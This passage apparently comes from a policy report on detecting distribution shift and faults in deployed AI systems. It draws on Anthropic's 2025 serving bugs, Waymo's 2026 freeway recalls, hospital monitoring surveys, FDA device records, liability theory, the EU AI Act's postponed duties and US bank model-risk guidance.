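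Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't freely examine the failed answers they needed in order to find or reproduce the faults, even though the company's own systems had produced those answers. Most customers would want such limits, and Anthropic promised better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

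An operator with access through two services could have helped narrow the search. The stray characters and the compiler bug did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. If fixed prompts had produced Thai characters through Anthropic's own API but never through Bedrock, the operator would have had good reason to suspect the serving system. The routing error would have been harder to catch. When it affected 0.8% of requests, 100 independent test requests had a 45% chance of missing it. At the peak, 20 requests would have had a 97% chance of hitting it. Many requests from one account would have been less informative, because they tended to reach the same server.

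Only Anthropic could trace the third fault to a compiler or withdraw the faulty code. Customers had to wait for an explanation. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began, a programmer's blog (Willison, 2025) quoted a notice from Anthropic that gave dates for two of the faults. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the matter as resolved on 17 September.

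### Waymo trains the model and runs the cars

Combining the developer and the operator in one company brings both halves of the information together, but that may not be enough to solve the problem. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the taxi service, so no customer contract restricts its engineers' access to the live data. Its cars still repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, even after it had repaired the software.

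The table shows what happened and when Waymo acted. The dates up to June come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 17 June, and from the updated version NHTSA received on 2 July. The later dates come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

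| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass signs for closed ramps and enter planned construction zones |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee starts to review the incidents, and then restricts freeway driving until new precautions are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
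| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on its driverless cars and begins to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
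| 17 November | News of a nationwide pause in driverless freeway rides |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo's pause of all US freeway operations affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall, and it was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

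It is unclear whether this was a distribution shift. Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* reports that Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so the cars may have been meeting kinds of closure that were rare in their training and testing. The first recall report gives two causes. One, failing to recognise a construction zone, would be consistent with a shift. The other, that the software "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, could happen even when the car had recognised the zone.

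Establishing a shift would require comparing the closures in Waymo's training and test data with those on the road. The recall report for the spring incidents doesn't include that comparison. It also doesn't give the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so nobody can use it to calculate whether the error rate rose. The software may have been equally bad at closures from the first day, and incidents may have increased only because the cars drove more. The evidence supports calling this a recurring performance failure, with shift as one possible cause.

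A different Waymo recall shows that recognising an unusual case is not always enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. A shift detector that flagged the water would have added no information, because the cars could already detect it.

Being both developer and operator did make Waymo quick to respond. Its committee met the day after the seven incursions in May, and the company could restrict freeway driving without asking anyone. It owned all 3,871 affected cars, so it knew which software each was running, and it updated them within two weeks. A developer with fifty hospital customers would have had to contact each one, and some might have kept using the old version.

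The repairs came quickly but did not stop the incidents. The precautions taken after cars drove past signs in Phoenix did not prevent the Bay Area incidents, in which cars drove between cones. The June software recognized construction zones better and made cars slow down when they might be in one, but the incidents had resumed by October. Three days after the November update, three more cars entered closed lanes.

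Rare errors make it hard to confirm that a repair worked, even with complete access to the live data. Suppose a company's cars wrongly enter one in every 1,000 road closures they meet. If the company releases a repair that does nothing, the fleet still has a 61% chance of handling the next 500 closures without an error. It would have to handle about 3,000 without an error before the record became strong evidence that the repair had helped. The company can test many more closures in simulation, but the results are useful only if the simulated closures resemble the ones the cars will meet.

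The same difficulty may have arisen with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update meant to fix this had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

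Waymo also depends on local knowledge from outside the company, even though it owns both the model and the fleet. Road authorities and construction crews know in advance where they will close a lane, much as a hospital knows when it will replace a scanner. Waymo's remedy in June included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one.

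Waymo and its regulator, the DMV, disagreed about the importance of the same incidents. Potter reports that the DMV saw "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrections had not fixed and an "imminent hazard to public safety", while Waymo described "largely isolated incidents". Before it lets the cars back on California's freeways, the DMV wants Waymo to prove that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

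## Who has the staff, the incentive and the legal duty to look?

Waymo has to satisfy a regulator before its cars can return to California's freeways. Few hospitals face that kind of pressure over a pneumonia classifier, so they largely decide for themselves how closely to monitor it.

### What hospitals report

The best figures on hospitals come from a US government brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). It uses an American Hospital Association survey, run between April and September 2024, that 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals answered. Of those hospitals, 71% used predictive AI through their electronic record systems, up from 66% in 2023. The brief's definition of predictive AI includes older statistical risk scores as well as machine learning.

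Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after launch. For all or most of their models, the shares were 71%, 57% and 58%.

Hospitals mostly made progress by checking more of their models. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked any model for accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%, but the share that checked all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71%. For bias, the share that checked all or most rose from 44% to 57%. The 2023 survey did not include a question about monitoring after launch, so there is no earlier figure for it.

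These answers don't show how many hospitals could detect a shift. The question was about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that tested a model once, a month after installing it, could truthfully answer yes. The respondent was usually the chief information officer, who may not know what each department does. On monitoring, 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% who reported none.

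The differences between hospitals are large. The table shows the percentage of AI-using hospitals of each type that did each check. Chang and colleagues don't label these figures as covering all or most models, but the figures match the totals for all or most models, not the higher totals.

| Type of hospital | Checked accuracy, 2023 | Checked accuracy, 2024 | Monitored after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
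| Independent | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66 | 76 | 62 |
| Rural | 57 | 60 | 51 |
| Urban | 65 | 75 | 62 |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61 | 65 | 53 |
| 400 beds or more | 65 | 74 | 65 |
| Government-owned | 55 | 53 | 48 |
| Non-profit | 60 | 72 | 56 |
| For-profit | 85 | 83 | 81 |
| Customers of the leading record-system vendor | 69 | 80 | 63 |
| Customers of other vendors | 53 | 52 | 49 |

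The national improvement in accuracy checks came mainly from hospitals in larger systems and those using the leading vendor. Independent hospitals did slightly worse than the year before. For-profit hospitals did best, perhaps because many belong to chains where one central team can check a model for every site.

Part of the gap between large and small hospitals comes from sample size. Both need 320 labelled cases, which take a radiologist 16 hours, to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. A hospital with 50 scans a day handles that many cases in about a week, while one with five a day needs 64 days and has to label every scan. Checking ten such tools four times a year would take the smaller hospital 640 hours of expert time, about a third of a full-time post. It would also run out of scans, since it produces only about 1,800 a year.

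The survey also covered who in the hospital or health system was accountable for evaluating models. Two-thirds of hospitals named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one of these, 38% named four or five, and only 3% named nobody.

When several groups are accountable, they may check the model thoroughly, or each may leave the work to another, as developers and hospitals sometimes do. IT staff ranked last among the groups hospitals named in the survey, although they are often the first to know about a change to the record system. Hospitals couldn't name their vendor, because every answer on the list was someone inside the hospital or its health system. The survey therefore doesn't show how many hospitals rely on the developer to monitor the model, even though 80% of those using predictive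 AI had models from their record-system vendor.

### Why another review gives 58.1%

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review by Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, gives a much gloomier picture of the same survey. It reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after launch in 2024, and that most of these lacked continuous drift detection.

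The figure comes from Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, who analysed the same survey responses. They report that 70.7% of hospitals checked accuracy, 56.9% checked bias and 58.1% monitored after launch. Rounded, these match the government's figures for hospitals that did so for all or most of their models. They mention that condition for the 2023 accuracy figure but not for the 58.1%, which the later review presents as the share of hospitals that monitored at all.

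The 79% and 58.1% figures are both correct, but they measure different things. Of the other 42% of hospitals, about 20% monitored some or a few of their models, 18% didn't know, and about 3% monitored none. None of the survey questions that Chang and colleagues reproduce mentions drift, so they don't support the claim about drift detection.

Conteh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hwang and others in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% did not assess bias. These figures may differ from the government's only because they include hospitals that don't use predictive AI. In 2023, 66% of hospitals used predictive AI and 80% of those checked accuracy, so about 53% of all hospitals did both, leaving 47%. The same calculation for bias leaves 52%. If so, most of the hospitals that Hwang's study counts as not assessing their AI did not use predictive AI.

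None of these sources has a newer national figure. Even the October 2026 review's information on monitoring after launch comes from answers given in 2024, before much of the recent spread of generative AI in hospitals.

### The 9% of devices with a surveillance plan

Evidence on developers is weaker because it comes from paperwork, not from asking developers what they do. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment, a figure they took from a review that Muralidharan and others published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024.

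That review covered 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, so nine per cent is about 62 devices. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes what is evidently the same study and reports that 3.6% of the devices' public summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity. For the nine per cent figure, Muralidharan and colleagues counted only devices with a prospective study for surveillance after sale, meaning one that follows the device in new patients. They would not have counted a company's plan to track complaints and rerun its accuracy tests every year.

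The figure is therefore old, and it describes what the documents contained, not what companies did. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that most public summaries did not give the design or timing of the study behind the clearance. Because summaries often omit such basic facts, the lack of a surveillance plan in one is weak evidence that the company had no plan. The 9% also can't be compared with the hospitals' 79%, because the 9% is a share of documents and the 79% comes from managers' answers about their own hospitals.

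The paperwork for newer devices is only slightly more encouraging. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) reported a predetermined change control plan, which covers updates agreed with the FDA in advance. Such a plan prepares a company to repair a model but doesn't require it to look for shift. Still, a company with a plan has at least thought about what might change.

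Nobody could use the FDA's database of adverse events to learn how often developers find drift. The American Hospital Association wanted to add an entry for distribution shift to this database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* studied its reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that much of the information is missing, vague or wrong, and that the risks from unrepresentative training data don't appear at all.

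### Giving the duty to the cheapest avoider

If neither the developer nor the operator reliably checks for distribution shift, the law could make one of them responsible. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

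The rule works well for shifts that one party can prevent alone. A hospital that plans to replace a scanner can warn the developer in a two-line email, while the developer would have to infer the replacement from weeks of images. The hospital is therefore the cheapest avoider and should be liable if it doesn't send the email. When a developer releases a faulty update, the developer is the cheapest avoider, because it knows the release date and can test the update first.

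Detecting many shifts takes work from both the developer and the operator. Suppose an unnoticed shift at one hospital would cause $100,000 of harm. To detect it in time, the developer has to spend $10,000 preparing a reference sample and thresholds for that hospital, and the hospital has to spend $15,000 labelling cases. Neither effort is useful without the other, but together they are worth the $25,000 because they prevent $100,000 of harm.

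The developer's share is cheaper, so a simple reading of the rule puts the whole cost of the harm on the developer. But then the hospital has no financial reason to label anything, and the developer's $10,000 is wasted. Putting the whole cost on the hospital fails for the same reason. Splitting the cost equally is better but may still fail. A hospital that expects the developer to do its part will spend $15,000 to avoid losing $50,000. If it expects the developer to do nothing, it will spend nothing, because it would lose the $50,000 anyway. The developer faces the same choice, so they may both do their part or both do nothing.

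When it is unclear who can avoid a harm most cheaply, Calabresi suggested putting the cost on the "best briber", the party that can most easily pay someone else to act. Here that is probably the developer, which already has a contract with each of its fifty hospitals. If it were liable for the $100,000, it could offer the hospital a $20,000 discount for labelled cases and still be much better off. But while the developer can count the labels it receives, it can't easily tell how carefully a radiologist studied each image.

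Another solution is to define each party's task in advance and make whoever skipped theirs pay. If both skipped, they share the cost. The hospital then does best by labelling, whatever it expects the developer to do. Labelling saves it $100,000 if the developer has done its part and $50,000 if it hasn't. The same is true for the developer. Neither party then has a reason to wait for the other, but somebody has to write the list of tasks, and a court or regulator has to be able to check whether they were done. The two-threshold agreements discussed at the MHRA's workshop would provide such a list for one hospital and one product.

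### A vendor with sales to lose and a hospital that pays for others

Patients suffer much of the harm from a missed shift, so the developer and the operator each have their own reasons not to look for one.

Take the developer first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its classifier has become less accurate without anyone noticing. Looking costs $5,000. If the company finds a fault and tells its customers, it loses $100,000 in sales. If it doesn't look and someone else exposes the fault later, it loses $400,000. Looking then costs it

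$5,000 + 0.10 × $100,000 = $15,000

on average, and not looking costs

0.10 × q × $400,000 = $40,000 × q

where q is the chance that someone else exposes the fault. The company saves money by looking only if q is above 37.5%. For a fault that floods nurses with alerts, q may be close to 100%. For one that makes the model miss more cases, it could be very low.

Looking is more worthwhile for the developer if it can repair the fault quietly, since it then loses few sales, and less worthwhile if the finding could be used against it in court. Either way, a hospital that audits a random sample of its cases protects its own patients and also raises q, which gives the developer a reason to look too. A registry that compares products also raises q. The threat of lost sales is probably weaker for a model that comes with the hospital's record system, because the hospital can't change vendors without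 replacing much else.

When one hospital pays to look for a fault, the others benefit too. The check takes sixteen hours of a radiologist's time, which costs $3,200 at $200 an hour. Suppose a faulty update has reached all fifty hospitals, and finding it would be worth $2,000 to the hospital that does the work and $1,000 to each of the other 49. The total benefit would be $51,000, but no hospital would gain enough on its own to justify spending $3,200, so each waits for another to do it. If all fifty split the bill equally, each would pay $64.

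This problem applies to faults that many hospitals share. When the cause is a hospital's own new scanner, that hospital gets most of the benefit of finding the fault. So incentives, like the sample sizes discussed earlier, favour the hospital for detecting local shifts and a developer or registry, which can spread the cost, for detecting widespread ones. But a hospital that is short of radiologists may not check even for local shifts.

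### The EU gives each party part of the work

The European Union's AI Act gives developers and operators separate duties. The main ones for "high-risk" AI, which includes many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, are in three articles.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Instructions for use that give the system's accuracy, its limits, and known circumstances that could affect performance | Knowing the conditions in which operators will use it |
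| 26 | Operator | Monitoring the system on the basis of those instructions, informing the developer where relevant, and suspending use if the system may present a risk | The quality of the instructions |
| 72 | Developer | Collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | Data from operators or other sources |

Poor instructions weaken the operator's monitoring as well as the developer's own compliance. The pneumonia classifier, for example, does worse on portable machines. A hospital that buys portable machines knows what to watch if the instructions give the classifier's accuracy on each type of machine. But it can faithfully follow instructions that give only the overall accuracy and never check whether the type of machine affects the results.

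The developer also depends on the operator for data. Article 72 requires the developer to analyse performance data that operators "may" provide, but Article 26 does not require a hospital to send scores and diagnoses regularly. The hospital must tell the developer and the authorities about a serious incident, such as a death that the system caused, but a slow fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% may never produce an event that anyone recognises as a serious incident. The developer therefore has to obtain the data by contract, and faces the privacy, secrecy and liability obstacles already described.

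Operators must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a sudden jump in alerts, but a hospital that wants to count cancers missed between screening rounds needs to keep its records longer.

The division is even less clear when a product is built on another company's model. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the developer of a general-purpose model can change how a medical product behaves by retraining the model, without the hospital doing anything. In their worked example, an updated model starts ranking patients differently in a triage tool. They recommend that the medical developer retest the tool, keep the last validated version ready, and tell the hospitals. The medical developer can do this only if it hears about the update. The Act requires the general-purpose developer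 to pass on documentation, but Khan and Saeed warn that the medical developer may have no practical way to enforce this, and advise writing the requirement into the purchase contract.

An operator can also become a developer under the law if it sells the system under its own name, gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose, or substantially modifies a high-risk system. A hospital that further trains a purchased classifier on its own X-rays might acquire the developer's duties.

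### Most of these duties do not apply yet

The EU postponed much of this in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI were due to start. Articles 13 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

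Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Formally, then, developers of high-risk AI already have to monitor their products. It is hard to see whom this binds in practice, because the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and most of the requirements against which a developer would check its product. Medical-device manufacturers, however, already have surveillance duties under the EU's device law, and in Britain the NHS asks hospitals in its guidance to monitor for drift.

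The European Union also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. To give developers more flexibility, the European Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. For medical devices, the Commission may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 13, where device law gives equal protection.

An exemption for older products may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date will be exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly. A single copy is enough to qualify, so if the company sells its classifier to one hospital in July 2028, it can go on selling the same version to others for years without taking on these duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

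This exemption suits ordinary machinery better than AI. Like MDMA's argument about locked models, it treats an unchanged design as a reason for fewer duties, even though the cases an AI system handles can still change. Khan and Saeed argue that retraining which alters a medical model's clinical performance should count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment. If regulators take a similar view of older products, a company could lose the exemption by retraining its classifier to correct for drift, so the exemption may even discourage repair.

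One part of the amendment should make some monitoring easier, because it now lets operators of high-risk AI use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. A hospital could use this to check whether a classifier has become less accurate for one ethnic group. But the data must not go to other parties, so the hospital can't rely on this provision to send the records to the developer. The provision also doesn't require anyone to check.

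### Banks have to test the models they buy

US bank supervisors put more of the responsibility on the operator. Chang and colleagues compare hospitals' committees to the "three lines of defense" in finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. Banks have done this for longer than hospitals, and examiners review their records.

The best-known statement of the approach is SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Under it, banks were expected to validate their own use of models they bought, by the same principles they applied to models they had built. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, and supervisors can revise it, so a bank has to check which version applies to it now. The 2011 text directly addressed what to do when a vendor won't explain its product, a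 problem hospitals still struggle with.

The bank was first supposed to require evidence of how the vendor had developed the model, test results, and a clear account of the model's limits. It was also supposed to check for distribution shift before making the first loan, by finding out what data the vendor had used and judging whether they resembled its own customers. The vendor was also expected to keep monitoring the model and to share the results with its clients.

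The guidance accepted that vendors would keep some details secret, in which case the bank should rely more on tests that need no access to the model's internals. One is sensitivity analysis, in which the bank changes one input at a time, such as an applicant's income, and checks whether the score changes sensibly. Another is benchmarking, which compares the model's outputs with those of a different model on the same cases. The bank should also compare the model's predictions with its own outcomes, and have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product or goes out of business.

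A hospital could copy most of this. It could run the pneumonia classifier on pairs of X-rays from the same patients, taken on fixed and portable machines, or run two companies' products side by side for a month. Neither test needs the training data. The bank's incentive and records would be harder to copy. A bank loses money when its credit model approves people who don't repay, so it has a strong reason to look for these errors, and its accounts record every default. But when the model wrongly turns down a good applicant, the loss falls mostly on the applicant and the bank never finds out, so banks, too, have less reason to look for errors that mostly harm other people.
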